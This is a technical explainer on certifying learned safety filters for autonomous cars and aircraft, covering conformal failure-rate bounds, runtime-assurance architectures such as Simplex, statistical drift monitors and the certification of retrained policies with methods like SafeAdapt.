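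This is a form of conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses results on sampled cases to give a guarantee for new cases from the same distribution. It gives each run a score, here the lowest margin with its sign reversed. A new run is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of scores, so its chance of failing is at most (*k* + 1) ÷ (*N* + 1). This bound is an average over all the samples the engineers might have drawn. The binomial formula gives a higher figure because it also allows for an unlucky sample. Lin and Bansal show that scenario optimisation, another way to get guarantees from random samples, leads to the same formula.

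The test doesn't assume that the value function is accurate or that the inference hypothesis holds, because it counts failures caused by errors in either. However, its result applies only to the main policy used in the simulated runs, whereas the proof for an exact safety filter holds for any main policy. Engineers who retrain the main policy therefore have to repeat the test.

### Separating bad inference from a bad filter

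Hu tested the highway filter against a fixed opponent trained to exploit the car, using ten-second runs and a cut-off of 0.1. The filter failed in 438 of 20,000 runs, or 2.19%. The upper bound on the failure rate is 2.66%, so the certified safety level is 97.34%. A cut-off of 0.7 raised this level to 98.7%, but a higher cut-off shrinks the safe set everywhere, including where the filter works well.

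Most of the failures came from the 475 runs in which inference failed. Of those runs, 338 (71%) failed, compared with only 0.5% of the others. This supports excluding the starting states from which inference is likely to fail and keeping the rest of the safe set.

To find them, Hu trained a classifier on a million simulated starting states. It predicts whether the person's movements will stay, for the whole run, within the set the car guards against. The trusted inference region contains the states that pass both this check and the cut-off. Hu then repeated the test with starting states drawn only from this region, a procedure called the Joint Inference-Safety Test.

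Of 20,000 runs, 107 failed, which gives a certified safety level of 99.21%. To certify the same level without the classifier, Hu had to raise the cut-off so far that it excluded many more starting states.

The bound holds even if the classifier makes mistakes, as long as engineers finish training it before the certification runs begin. If the classifier lets in a bad state, runs from that state can fail and count against the system. This did happen, as inference was wrong in 101 of the 107 failures. Failures in runs with correct inference also fell, from 100 to 6, so the classifier seems to exclude states that are difficult for other reasons too.

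### The refused starting states

The classifier rejected 4.67% of a separate set of 200,000 starting states. The certificate does not cover these states, so the car needs a fallback. According to Hu, the system can decline to drive, which in assisted driving means handing control back to the driver. Alternatively, it can switch to a more conservative filter that has its own certificate for that state.

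The 99.21% figure leaves out the refused cases, so it is not directly comparable with the 97.34% figure. Suppose the car refuses 4.67% of encounters. The certified filter handles the other 95.33% and fails in at most 0.79% of them, which adds at most 0.75 percentage points to the overall failure rate. The direct test certified a failure rate of at most 2.66% across all encounters. So the trusted region improves the overall bound only if whatever takes over fails in less than about 41% of the refused encounters.

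Engineers need to test the fallback on the states the classifier picks out, because those states are difficult and the fallback may fail more often in them. The learned worst-case filter, an obvious candidate for the fallback, failed in 22.3% of Hu and colleagues' trials against a similar opponent. If it did no worse in the refused encounters, the overall bound would be about 1.8%.

The refusal also has to come early enough for the driver to brake. The car in the earlier worked example travels at 10 metres per second. If it refused at the 10-metre mark and the driver took one second to react, the car would have reached the crossing point by the time the driver touched the brake.

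### What the percentage leaves out

The bound applies to the opponent used in the simulation. Hu argues that a less aggressive person should cause fewer failures, which is plausible, but a more effective attacker could cause many more. A certificate based on one trained attacker doesn't rule out that possibility. In Hu and colleagues' earlier trials, the failure rate of the belief-conditioned policy ranged from 0.5% with an ordinary walker to 36.4% with an opponent that violated the inference hypothesis.

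The bound also applies only if starting states, including the car's starting beliefs, are drawn as they were in the test. As with a changed mix of tasks, the bound rises tenfold, to 7.9%, if some starting states are up to ten times as common in use as in the test. If some starting states in use never came up in the test, there is no bound. Rahaman, Deshmukh and Hota (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, warn that conformal guarantees for motion planning fail when the environment changes after training. They address this with a generative model of environments and a robust form of conformal prediction that allows for the model's errors. This only partly solves the problem, because it depends on how far the real environment differs from the model.

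The ten-second horizon is another limit. For longer encounters, Hu suggests checking repeatedly whether the current state is still in the trusted region. Over a minute, the six bounds of 0.79% add up to 4.7%, but this sum is valid only if each ten-second period starts from states like those in the test. Later periods may not, because the car's own driving determines where they start. Simulating the whole minute avoids this problem. Hu also mentions a stricter test, which counts a run as a failure whenever the system leaves the safe set, even if it hits nothing.

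Trying several versions of a filter and certifying the best one can also make a bound misleading. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Conformal Policy Control* that choosing the most aggressive candidate that still looks safe favours candidates whose risk the data understate. Suppose engineers test 20 unsafe filters and each has an independent 5% chance of passing by luck. The chance that at least one passes is 64%. If each filter's chance of passing is at most β = 0.00001 instead, the chance that at least one passes is at most 0.02%.

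If the result is disappointing, Hu advises accepting a higher failure rate, raising the cut-off or increasing the number of runs. A new cut-off changes when the filter intervenes, so the old runs are no longer evidence about the system. The final certificate remains valid if engineers use fresh runs for each attempt and add up the values of β.

### People who respond to the system

The 99.21% reflects how Hu's simulated opponent reacts to the car within each run, but not how people's behavior changes once they are used to the car. For example, pedestrians who find that the car always gives way may start stepping out sooner. Hu assumes that the filter doesn't change the distribution of encounters and acknowledges that the guarantee may fail if it does.

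The problem becomes circular when engineers use recorded behaviour to set the controller. Suppose a car predicts a pedestrian's path and stays outside a circle around each predicted position, with a radius based on past prediction errors. If the radius changes, the car drives differently and the pedestrian responds differently, so the prediction errors change too.

Adding a measured safety margin can make a safe system unsafe, as Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues show in *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026). In their example, a position *x* must not fall below zero. The engineers' model predicts that a positive command raises *x*, but it actually lowers *x*. While the engineers collect data, the controller issues only negative commands, so *x* rises and every run is safe. The filter then uses the measured model error as its margin and requires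 a positive command when *x* is near zero, which pushes *x* out of the safe set. The larger the measured error, the larger the command it requires.

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, avoid the circularity by changing the radius in rounds. They start with a radius *r* that is large enough to be safe. In each round, the car drives many times with the current radius, and the engineers take a high percentile of the prediction errors, *q*. The next radius *r*′ must cover *q* plus the most that the pedestrian's path could change in response to the car's new plan:

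*r*′ ≥ *q* + κ |*r*′ − *r*|.

The constant κ combines how strongly the car's plan responds to the radius with how strongly the pedestrian responds to the plan. If *r* is 2 metres, *q* is 1 metre and κ is 0.25, the smallest permitted new radius is 1.2 metres. The radius shrinks by 0.8 metres, so the allowance added to *q* is 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2 metres. A method that ignored the pedestrian's response would have set the new radius to 1 metre.

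The test used a simulated car and pedestrian, with 1,000 runs per round and a target of 90% of pedestrians staying inside the predicted region. The method met the target in every round while reducing the radius to about 0.78. With recalibration each round but no allowance, the share of pedestrians staying inside fell to almost zero in the early rounds and later recovered. With only one calibration, it fell to almost zero and stayed there. A pedestrian who leaves the region doesn't necessarily get hit, but the guarantee no longer covers that encounter.

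In a second test, with six simulated drones, every method avoided all collisions, including those without the allowance. The other drones had learned to avoid collisions by training alongside similar drones, so their behaviour changed little when the tested drone changed its policy. The effect of this kind of shift therefore depends on which other agents are present.

The guarantee holds after each update, which makes it useful for certification, but it needs a valid value of κ. The allowance adds up the possible effects of a change over every time step. If a difference in the pedestrian's position can grow by 5% per step, the growth factor over 50 steps is about 209, compared with 50 if the difference stays constant. κ must be below 1 for the simple update rule and below one third for the proof that the radius settles. The drone test used a κ of 0.6, so that proof doesn't apply to it.

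The method doesn't fit some human decisions. For example, a pedestrian might cross if the car slows below a certain speed and wait otherwise. A tiny change in the car's speed could then move the pedestrian's path by several metres, and no fixed κ could cover this. Each round's guarantee also has up to a 5% chance of being wrong. Over 20 rounds, these upper limits add up to 100%, so the method doesn't guarantee that every round is safe.

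In *Who Moved My Distribution?*, Binny and Dixit (2025) instead repeat calibration and driving until the predicted regions stop changing. This always converges if any change in behaviour, after passing through the calibration and the controller, produces a smaller change in behaviour. The guarantee applies only after convergence.

They compared four versions in simulation. The second and fifth columns give the share of predictions where the other agent's true position fell outside the predicted region.

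| Method | Two agents: outside region (target 15%) | Collisions | Success | Three agents: outside region (target 10%) | Collisions | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No conformal prediction | – | 43% | 57% | – | 35.17% | 24.5% |
| One calibration | 0.3% | 0% | 90.5% | 40.4% | 2.33% | 88.5% |
| Repeated calibration | 12.35% | 0.5% | 96.5% | 11.03% | 1% | 87.5% |
| Repeated calibration and retraining of the predictor | 4.1% | 1.5% | 97% | 7.1% | 0% | 97% |

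The same calibration made the regions much too large with two agents and too small with three. The two agents sometimes blocked each other, while the regions for three agents missed the true position four times as often as intended. An engineer therefore can't assume that ignoring people's responses will only make the regions too large.

The collision figures are less informative. The two-agent results come from 200 test runs, and even zero collisions in 200 runs is compatible with a true collision rate of 1.5%. In the three-agent test, repeated calibration without retraining slightly missed its target. Its regions also started changing again when Binny and Dixit ran it for longer, which suggests the apparent convergence was temporary.

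Later work extends the approach based on allowances. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues (2026) apply it to safety filters that must handle errors in a learned model of the machine. Cherenson and Panagou (2026), in *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems*, apply it to teams of robots, where a mission might require at least four of five robots to stay within their error limits.

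Such methods need a known limit on the shift. Where the shift is hard to measure, the survey *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) suggests adaptive methods, which adjust during operation but offer a weaker guarantee. For example, the method in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) limits how often, on average over time, the system takes actions that the learned value function classifies as unsafe, but it doesn't limit the chance of a collision in any one encounter.

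Hu leaves the use of such methods with belief-conditioned filters to future work. One simple way to combine them would be to define failure more strictly. If engineers could show that people's responses lower the smallest margin in a run by at most half a metre, they could count every run whose smallest margin is below half a metre as a failure. The binomial bound would then also cover the changed behaviour. The half metre would be hard to justify, especially for people who are trying to mislead the car.

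### What an assessor should ask to see

An assessor who receives a certificate of this kind should ask for:

- **The full count.** This means *N*, *k*, *p*, β and the cut-off, along with the number of filters and cut-offs the engineers tried before this one and whether each attempt used fresh runs.
- **The source of the starting states.** The engineers should compare the sampled positions, speeds and beliefs with recorded encounters, and identify any recorded situations that the sampling could not produce.
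- **The opponents.** The assessor needs to know whether the opponent could observe the car's belief and break the inference hypothesis, and how the results change with several independently trained attackers.
- **The failures themselves.** They should be sorted by type of person, by location and by whether inference had failed, because an average can hide a problem with one group, as in the mobility scooter example.
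- **The refused cases.** The evidence should include how often the car would refuse in normal use, how much time remains when it does, and a separate test of the fallback from those states. The classifier's error rate (0.92% in Hu's test) should be split into states it wrongly accepts and states it wrongly refuses.
- **The tested version.** The filter, main policy and update rule in the simulation should be identical to those in the car.
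- **Evidence about the simulator.** A bound on simulated failures is only as good as the simulated tyres, sensors and people, so the engineers should show how closely simulated encounters match real ones.
- **The allowance for people's responses.** If the certificate includes one, the engineers should explain where the limit comes from and test it with people who have had time to get used to the car. If it doesn't, the certificate should say that it assumes people's behaviour will stay the same.

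## Monitoring the guarantee's assumptions during operation

Engineers cannot know before deployment whether real encounters will resemble the simulated ones, but they can use runtime monitors to check some of the certificate's assumptions while the car is driving. Each monitor must trigger a response when its condition fails: a stricter filter, a switch to the fixed-worst-case policy, a handover to a person, or a stop.

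### What to watch

The car's safety filter already monitors the remaining safety margin through the value *V*(*z*). Engineers can also track the value under the fixed worst case, which shows whether a policy that ignores beliefs could still keep the car safe if the inference is wrong.

A monitor can also compare each of the person's movements with the set *Û*(*z*) that the car was guarding against. If the movement fits a type the car had set aside, the car should go back to guarding against every type. If it fits no listed type, as with the cyclist in the worked example, the fixed worst case doesn't cover it either. The car should then stop if it safely can, and the engineers need to revise the list.

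Low confidence in the inference can give a warning before any violation, for instance if the car keeps repeating Hu's reliability check during an encounter. Zheng and colleagues recommend that, as uncertainty grows, the system first tighten its operating conditions, then block individual actions, and finally hand control to a verified safe controller. They caution that neither an uncertainty estimate nor a threshold found by testing is a formal guarantee. Monitoring confidence is also a poor defence against a fast person who imitates a slow gait, because the car becomes confident in the wrong type.

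A change in how often people step outside the predicted bound shows up only over many encounters. If they do so more often than the certificate allows, the whole fleet should return to assuming the fixed worst case, or stop operating in the affected places, until engineers have repeated the tests.

### A simple controller behind a complex one

The usual design for acting on such alarms is the Simplex architecture, in which a simple, verified controller can take over from a complex one. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) addresses how factories can upgrade their software without shutting down. The standard precaution was to run copies of a program on several computers and follow the majority. With that setup, an upgrade has no effect until a majority of the copies have it, and by then a single bug in it can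 bring down the system.

Sha and colleagues therefore let the computers produce different outputs, provided each one keeps the machine within the same safety limits. They compare this to an aircraft's oxygen masks, which work differently from cabin pressurisation but also keep the passengers alive. In one demonstration, they invited the audience to insert bugs into software balancing an upright pendulum. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applied the design to a process used in making computer chips.

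According to Crenshaw (2008), the idea in Sha's 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" applies well beyond control systems. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates it with sorting. A fast program that nobody can verify sorts a list, and a simple checker tests whether the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, a slow but verified program sorts the list instead.

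A machine often can't check in this way whether a control command is correct, so it checks whether the simple controller could still recover after the command, as a safety filter does. Sha gives the example of the Boeing 777. Its normal flight software is new and complex, while its backup uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal software should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the backup can handle.

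*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace advance verification of the backup. In one case study, neural networks prevented collisions in groups of F-16s even though the controllers sometimes issued unsafe commands. This matters for belief-conditioned filters, whose fallback policy is often a neural network. At a road crossing, though, the check would have to cover everything the person might do during the fallback manoeuvre, so engineers would again have to choose between assuming a fixed worst case and relying on the car's beliefs.

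### The aviation standard

Testing alone can't show that a system meets commercial aviation's safety target. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* gives the threshold for an "extremely improbable" failure as one in a billion flight hours. At the confidence level Hu used, engineers would need about 11.5 billion hours without a failure, or 1.3 million years of continuous flight, to certify that a system meets this threshold.

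*Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), from the international standards body ASTM, lets drone makers include software that they could not certify by traditional methods, provided that a monitor, a switch and a recovery function surround it. Designers have to define two boundaries. Crossing the outer one counts as a failure, and crossing the inner one triggers the recovery function, which has the space between them to work in.

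The standard also defines where this protection applies. Let *D*_M be the states in which some monitor can detect misbehaviour, and *D*_R the states from which some recovery function can keep the aircraft safe. The protected region is the overlap, *D*_M ∩ *D*_R, and designers must ensure that the aircraft uses the system only there. ASTM recommends specifying an acceptable false-alarm rate and preventing rapid switching back and forth between controllers.

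The recovery function may use only data that the system has validated, which is a difficult requirement for belief-conditioned guarantees. An aircraft can check that a compass reading lies between 0 and 360 degrees and agrees with other sensors, but no comparable check exists for a belief about a stranger's intentions. A recovery function that uses only positions and speeds, such as the fixed-worst-case policy, would meet this requirement more easily.

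### Use in flight

The F-16's automatic ground-collision avoidance system already uses run-time assurance, with the human pilot as the complex, unverified controller. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, a page from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014.

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a flight test of a smoother kind of intervention, using a system called Guardrails on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16. Guardrails continually simulates a level 180-degree turn as a backup manoeuvre and calculates how close the aircraft would come to breaking a limit. As that margin shrinks, it gradually blends the pilot's commands with those of the backup manoeuvre.

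Over five flights in September 2024, the system passed all 14 tests, including some in which the pilot tried to break the limits. In one test, the pilot tried to climb above 22,700 feet and then to descend below 18,700 feet. Guardrails kept the aircraft between those altitudes without taking full control. In another, it stopped the pilot from turning across a virtual fence despite about 25 seconds of aggressive commands.

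The test of acceleration limits was less successful. In Singletary and colleagues' model, the aircraft never overshoots a commanded acceleration, so limiting the command should have been enough. In flight, actuator delay pushed the measured acceleration past the limits by fractions of a *g* (the acceleration due to gravity). This did no harm, but it means designers need to leave a margin for delay even when their proof doesn't require one. The flights also involved fixed limits and no other agents, so they tested the architecture but not whether it could cope with mistaken beliefs about people.

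The X-62 has also flown under AI control. The Air Current, an aviation news site, reports that a separate safety system, first proven in the late 1990s, monitors more than 200 limits during these flights. In April 2026, according to ExecutiveGov, the US Air Force Test Pilot School ran two more test campaigns to show that the aircraft could follow AI commands without exceeding limits set by its operators. Aerospace Testing International reports that one campaign included an autonomous agent from an outside supplier.

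### The alarm must leave time to recover

To keep a system safe, something must be able to respond when a monitor detects a problem. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* describes a student pilot who passed out during a tight turn over Arizona in May 2016. His F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A recorded voice told him to pull up, and an instructor in another aircraft radioed three increasingly urgent orders to recover. The warnings were accurate, but the pilot was unconscious and could not act on them. The aircraft's automatic system then levelled the wings and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

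The aircraft had been losing more than 900 feet a second, so another three or four seconds of delay would probably have been fatal. A handover to a human driver has the same weakness, because it counts as a recovery only if the driver is ready to take control.

Suppose an assumption fails at time *t*, the monitor takes *d* seconds to detect the failure, and the system takes *s* seconds to switch controllers. The fallback policy can guarantee safety only if the system's state at time *t* + *d* + *s* is still in that policy's safe set. ASTM requires designers to account for every delay between the first sensor reading and the end of the recovery.

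For a design with three computers, Sha and colleagues proved that the system takes control away from a faulty controller within two sampling periods of the fault becoming detectable, where the sampling period is the longest used by any of the computers. If that period is 0.1 seconds, a car moving at 10 metres per second can travel up to 2 metres before the switch. It then needs 10 metres to stop, so the fault has to become detectable at least 12 metres before the crossing point.

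Belief-conditioned guarantees make this condition harder to meet. In the worked example, after two slow readings, the car may drive on from the 10-metre mark if the person is at least 5 metres from the crossing point, whereas the fixed worst case requires 8 metres. Suppose the person is 6 metres away and starts to sprint just after the car passes the mark. The car can no longer stop in time, even if a monitor detects the sprint instantly.

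This problem affects every state that a belief-conditioned guarantee adds to the safe set. By definition, the fixed-worst-case calculation excludes those states, because no policy can guarantee safety from them if the person can make any movement on the list. Switching to the fixed-worst-case policy after a violation may still help, since real people rarely make the most harmful movements, but it doesn't restore a guarantee.

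### A test that engineers can read at any time

Drift calls for a statistical test, because an occasional violation is normal. Suppose the certificate allows violations in at most 1% of encounters, and the engineers want to know if the rate has risen to 5%. They keep a running measure of the evidence, which starts at 1:

- An encounter with a violation is five times as likely at a rate of 5% as at 1%, so it multiplies the evidence by 5.
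- A normal encounter is slightly less likely at the higher rate, so it multiplies the evidence by 0.95 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.96.
- The alarm sounds when the evidence reaches 100.

For example, after 30 normal encounters the evidence has fallen to 0.29, and a violation at the next encounter raises it to 1.45. Suppose four more violations follow, after gaps of 10, 10, 5 and 5 normal encounters. The evidence after each of these violations is 4.8, 15.9, 64.7 and 263, so the alarm sounds at the 65th encounter.

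If the true rate is 1%, the average multiplier is 0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × 0.96 = 1, so the evidence does not grow on average. Statisticians call such a quantity a test martingale and its current value an e-value. As with the harm bound in the section on Bayesian planning, the chance that the evidence will ever reach 100 is at most 1 in 100, however often the engineers look. An ordinary test with a 1% false-alarm rate, run on fresh data every day, would have a 63% chance of at least one false alarm within 100 days.

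If the true rate is 5%, the logarithm of the evidence grows by an average of 0.05 × ln 5 + 0.95 × ln 0.96 = 0.041 per encounter. To reach 100, the logarithm has to grow by ln 100 = 4.6, which takes about 110 encounters. The same calculation gives approximate figures for other rates:

| True rate of violations | Encounters before the alarm | Violations before the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | Usually no alarm | – |
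| 3% | 560 | 17 |
| 5% | 110 | 6 |
| 10% | 37 | 4 |
| 20% | 16 | 3 |

The real averages are somewhat higher, because a violation usually carries the evidence well past 100.

This is too slow if one violation can be fatal. In Hu's simulations, 71% of the runs in which inference failed ended in a safety failure. At that rate, the six or so violations before the alarm would lead to about four safety failures. The test would need three violations to raise the alarm even if every encounter produced one. The car therefore has to respond to each violation immediately, while the test determines whether the fleet should keep operating under its certificate.

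A fleet can gather evidence quickly. If 1,000 cars each have ten encounters a day, 110 encounters take about 16 minutes. But pooling data from all crossings can hide a local problem. If the rate rises to 5% at only one of 50 equally busy crossings, the overall rate is 1.08%, and the alarm will probably never sound. Engineers can run a separate test at each crossing and average the 50 e-values. The average also has at most a 1% chance of ever falsely reaching 100. To bring the average to 100 on its own, the affected crossing's e-value would have to reach about 5,000, which takes roughly 206 encounters there, or about a day.

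The engineers should count each encounter once. If they counted every video frame, one unusual person could cause three violations in a row and set off the alarm immediately.

The table also shows that the test can miss a doubling of the permitted rate, because the evidence tends to shrink when the true rate is below about 2.5%. Engineers can average several tests designed for different rates, such as 2%, 5% and 20%. The combined test would detect a rate of 2% after roughly 1,500 encounters, 5% after nearly 140, and 20% after about 13.

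### When the change comes late

The calculation above assumes that the rate is already 5% when the test begins. If the fleet first has 1,000 encounters at the permitted rate of 1%, the evidence typically falls to about one fifty-billionth. If the rate then rises to 5%, the alarm would take about 710 encounters instead of 110.

In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed a method that solves this problem by never letting the evidence fall below its starting point, but this weakens the protection against false alarms. With an alarm level of 100, the method guarantees only that false alarms will be at least 100 encounters apart on average. The fleet has 10,000 encounters a day, so to guarantee an average of at least 100 days between false alarms, the engineers would have to raise the alarm level to one million. Detecting a rise to 5% would then take about 335 encounters. *Monitoring for Shifts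 at Unknown Times* (2026) develops a parameter-free test martingale for changes of this kind.

Averaging performance over the whole period causes a similar delay. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) looks only for harmful shifts, meaning changes that make a deployed model perform much worse. It compares the model's average risk since deployment with its normal risk. If the violation rate is 1% for the first 1,000 encounters and 5% after that, the average reaches 2% only after another 333 encounters.

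### Learning what is normal from a sample

The certificate in this example states a permitted rate, but many monitors have to learn what normal behaviour looks like from a sample. A conformal test martingale ranks each new score, such as a prediction error, against earlier ones. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely, and evidence of a change grows when the ranks stop looking random.

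*WATCH* (2025) extends this method to help distinguish a change in the mix of situations, such as cars driving past more hospitals, from a change in how people behave in the same situations. Engineers might handle a new mix by recalculating the certified failure rate, but if people behave differently, the car's update rule may be wrong.

Adding new observations to the reference sample can hide a change, because the sample gradually fills with data from after the change. In *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, Kuang and Xia (2026) keep the sample fixed and correct for reusing it. Their method detected changes better than an earlier martingale test on synthetic and real data.

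Kuang and Xia also prove that a reference sample of fixed size limits the power of any test that makes no assumptions about the distribution. Suppose, for example, that the engineers have a reference sample of 20 encounters. The chance that it contains no violations is 82% if the normal rate is 1%, and 36% if it is 5%. The test has to keep false alarms below 1% even if the normal rate was 5% all along, and only the reference sample can distinguish that case from a real rise. The test can therefore detect a rise from 1% to 5% with a probability of at most 0.01 + 0.82 − 0.36 = 0.47, however long it runs. With 100 reference encounters, the limit is about 0.81.

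If the certificate states a permitted rate, the test no longer has to estimate what is normal, which removes this ceiling. A car can also detect immediately when a movement falls outside the predicted bound. Checking a language-model agent's output is harder, though *E-valuator* (2025) applies sequential tests to the programs that check it.

### Monitoring as an alternative to belief-conditioned guarantees

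A designer could leave beliefs out of the certificate. The main policy would use whatever the car has learned, and a verified fixed-worst-case controller would take over whenever the margin ran out. The guarantee would be as simple as any other fixed-worst-case guarantee, and it would fit the aviation standard well. But the car could never leave the worst-case safe set, so it would still have to stop for the slow walker 6 metres from the crossing point.

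A more permissive design lets the car leave that set as long as the monitor finds nothing wrong. The monitor that Tian and colleagues tested in a roundabout works roughly like this. However, such a system doesn't calculate in advance whether it will react soon enough. The belief-conditioned calculation does, so it makes the car brake for the person 4.5 metres away.

The belief-conditioned calculation can't establish whether the inference hypothesis holds in real traffic, so this has to be monitored after deployment. In Hu's first certification test, inference failed in 2.4% of runs. If that rate rose to 5% in real traffic and nothing else changed, the overall failure rate would rise from 2.2% to about 4.0%, above the certified limit of 2.66%.

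The two methods therefore work best together, and monitoring helps most when it acts before the car depends on its beliefs. A certifier should ask how much time the car spends in states that only the belief-conditioned guarantee covers, and what the car does to reduce that time when its confidence is low. Slowing down is often enough. At 5 metres per second, the car in the worked example needs 2.5 metres to stop. Once it is closer than that to the crossing point, it can no longer stop in time, but it reaches the point within half a second. Even a fast person covers only 4 metres in that time, so if the person is 6 metres away when the car can no longer stop, the car can pass safely whichever type they are.

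## Certifying changes to the weights or the learning rule

When a monitor shows that a car keeps mispredicting what people will do, the obvious remedy is to retrain its prediction network. Retraining replaces the update rule, so the safe sets that engineers computed with the old rule no longer apply.

Even a small update can change whether a car brakes, without any change to the threshold, the main policy or the brakes. The car in the worked example assumes that its camera is right three times out of four, so each reading multiplies the odds by three. Suppose an update raises the assumed accuracy to nine times out of ten, but the camera stays the same. A single slow reading now lowers the probability of the fast type from 0.5 to 0.10, below the threshold of 0.2. Before the update, a car that first saw the person from 15 metres braked after its one slow reading. Now it can drive on, although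 a fast person still gives a slow reading in 25% of cases.

Engineers could work out in advance which updates won't change the car's decisions. If each reading multiplies the odds by *k*, the probability of the fast type is 1/(1 + *k*) after one slow reading and 1/(1 + *k*²) after two. The car still brakes after one reading and may drive on after two if *k* is above 2 and no higher than 4, which means an assumed accuracy between 67% and 80%. But limiting *k* to this range only controls how the car responds to its readings. If the update also makes the camera worse at recognising fast people, more of them will look slow twice in a row, so a certifier also needs new evidence of the camera's accuracy.

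### Four options for a certifier

A certifier can freeze the system, certify every new version, approve a range of changes in advance, or bound the effects of any change.

Freezing the weights keeps the test results relevant, because the tested version is the one in use. But tyres still wear, and people may change how they cross the road. The system's behaviour can also change, because the car's beliefs or an agent's context can change while the weights stay fixed.

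Certifying each version is a good approach when updates are rare. Hu's test takes 20,000 ten-second runs, about 56 hours of simulated driving, which computers can do in parallel. Each certificate has at most a one in 100,000 chance of being wrong because of an unlucky sample. That risk is negligible with one update a year, but with an update every two hours, the chance of at least one wrong certificate rises to as much as 4.4% a year.

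Approving a range in advance, like the range for *k*, avoids this repeated work, but engineers must then describe the permitted changes precisely enough to analyse them before any new versions exist.

A safety filter is the usual way to bound the effects of retraining the main policy. Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SAFEADAPT*, object that a filter may hide that a retrained policy has forgotten how to behave safely. Engineers can partly address this by tracking how often the filter intervenes after each update.

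Another way to bound the effects is to limit how much more likely an update can make any action. Anisimov and colleagues discuss a method of this kind called SPoRt, whose guarantee weakens as runs get longer. Suppose no action becomes more than 1.1 times as likely at any step. Over 100 steps, a sequence of actions could become 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800, times as likely. If the old policy failed once in a million runs, the upper limit on the new policy's failure rate would be about 1.4%. By 150 steps the limit is above 100%, so it no longer guarantees anything.

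### SafeAdapt: a region of safe weights

SafeAdapt approves in advance a range of changes to a whole neural network. It starts with a policy that is safe on one task and lets it learn a second without becoming unsafe on the first.

The engineers supply a function that labels an action as unsafe in a given state if it has any chance of leading to a violation at the next step. A state is safety-critical if at least one action there is unsafe. The policy counts as safe if its highest-ranked action is safe in every safety-critical state. The method has three phases.

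The computer lists every safety-critical state with its safe actions. The list includes states that the current policy never visits, because a retrained policy may visit them.

**Finding the region.** The algorithm looks for a range around each weight such that the policy stays safe for every combination of weights within those ranges. The ranges together form a box, which the algorithm makes as large as it can. Anisimov and colleagues call this box a Rashomon set.

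Suppose a policy has only two weights, a score of 2 for braking and a score of 1 for driving on. If each weight can move by up to 0.4, braking scores at least 1.6 and driving on at most 1.4, so the policy always brakes. If each can move by 0.5, the two scores could tie. For a real network, interval bound propagation computes such intervals layer by layer. The intervals always contain every possible value, but in deep networks they become wider than necessary, which makes the certified box of weight changes smaller than it could be.

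To check safety, the algorithm adds up the probabilities that the policy gives to the safe actions. If no state has more than *M* safe actions, the total must exceed *M*/(1 + *M*) in every safety-critical state. With three safe actions and one unsafe one, the safe actions together need more than 75%. At least one of them then has more than 25% and the unsafe action has less than 25%, so the most probable action, which the policy picks, is safe.

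Raising the total probability of safe actions without enforcing this threshold can make a policy worse. Suppose a policy picks the most probable action, and two safe actions have probabilities of 0.45 and 0.15 while an unsafe one has 0.40. The policy picks a safe action. If training changes these probabilities to 0.38, 0.23 and 0.39, the safe total rises from 0.60 to 0.61, but the policy now picks the unsafe action.

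**Training inside the region.** The policy learns the new task with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. After every step, the computer moves any weight that has left its range back to the nearest end of that range. In the tiny example, if training lowered the braking weight from 2 to 1.3, the computer would reset it to 1.6. The guarantee therefore holds throughout training. This method works with any learning algorithm that adjusts weights gradually.

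Anisimov and colleagues tested this on two grid games, with ten training runs for each method. They compared SafeAdapt with unrestricted training and with elastic weight consolidation, which penalises but doesn't forbid changes to weights that were important for the old task. In one of the games, Frozen Lake, an agent has to reach a goal without falling through holes in the ice, and the new task moves the holes.

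| Grid and method | Old task: critical states with a safe choice | Old task: safe episodes | Old task: reward | New task: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4, unrestricted | 88% | 10% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 × 4, elastic weight consolidation | 94% | 60% | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| 4 × 4, SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 8 × 8, unrestricted | 49% | 0% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 8 × 8, elastic weight consolidation | 79% | 12% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
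| 8 × 8, SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.88 | 0.88 |

On the small grid, unrestricted training made the policy unsafe in only 12% of the critical states, but those states lay on its route and 90% of episodes ended badly.

The reverse happened in the other game, Poisoned Apple. Unrestricted training left the policy unsafe in 7% of critical states on average, but every episode was safe because the agent never reached the unsafe states. A certifier who only watched episodes would have missed this loss of safety. SafeAdapt kept the policy safe in every critical state in this game too, but the agent's reward on the old task fell from 1.96 to 0.91, the same as with unrestricted training. SafeAdapt preserves safety on the old task, but the agent may still forget how to do that task well.

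### What SafeAdapt leaves out

The guarantee does not cover safety on the new task, so an agent that reliably avoids the old holes could fall into the new ones. To cover both tasks, engineers would need labels for both and a policy that is already safe on both. The box may also contain no policy that performs the new task well, which probably explains part of the drop to 0.88 on the larger grid.

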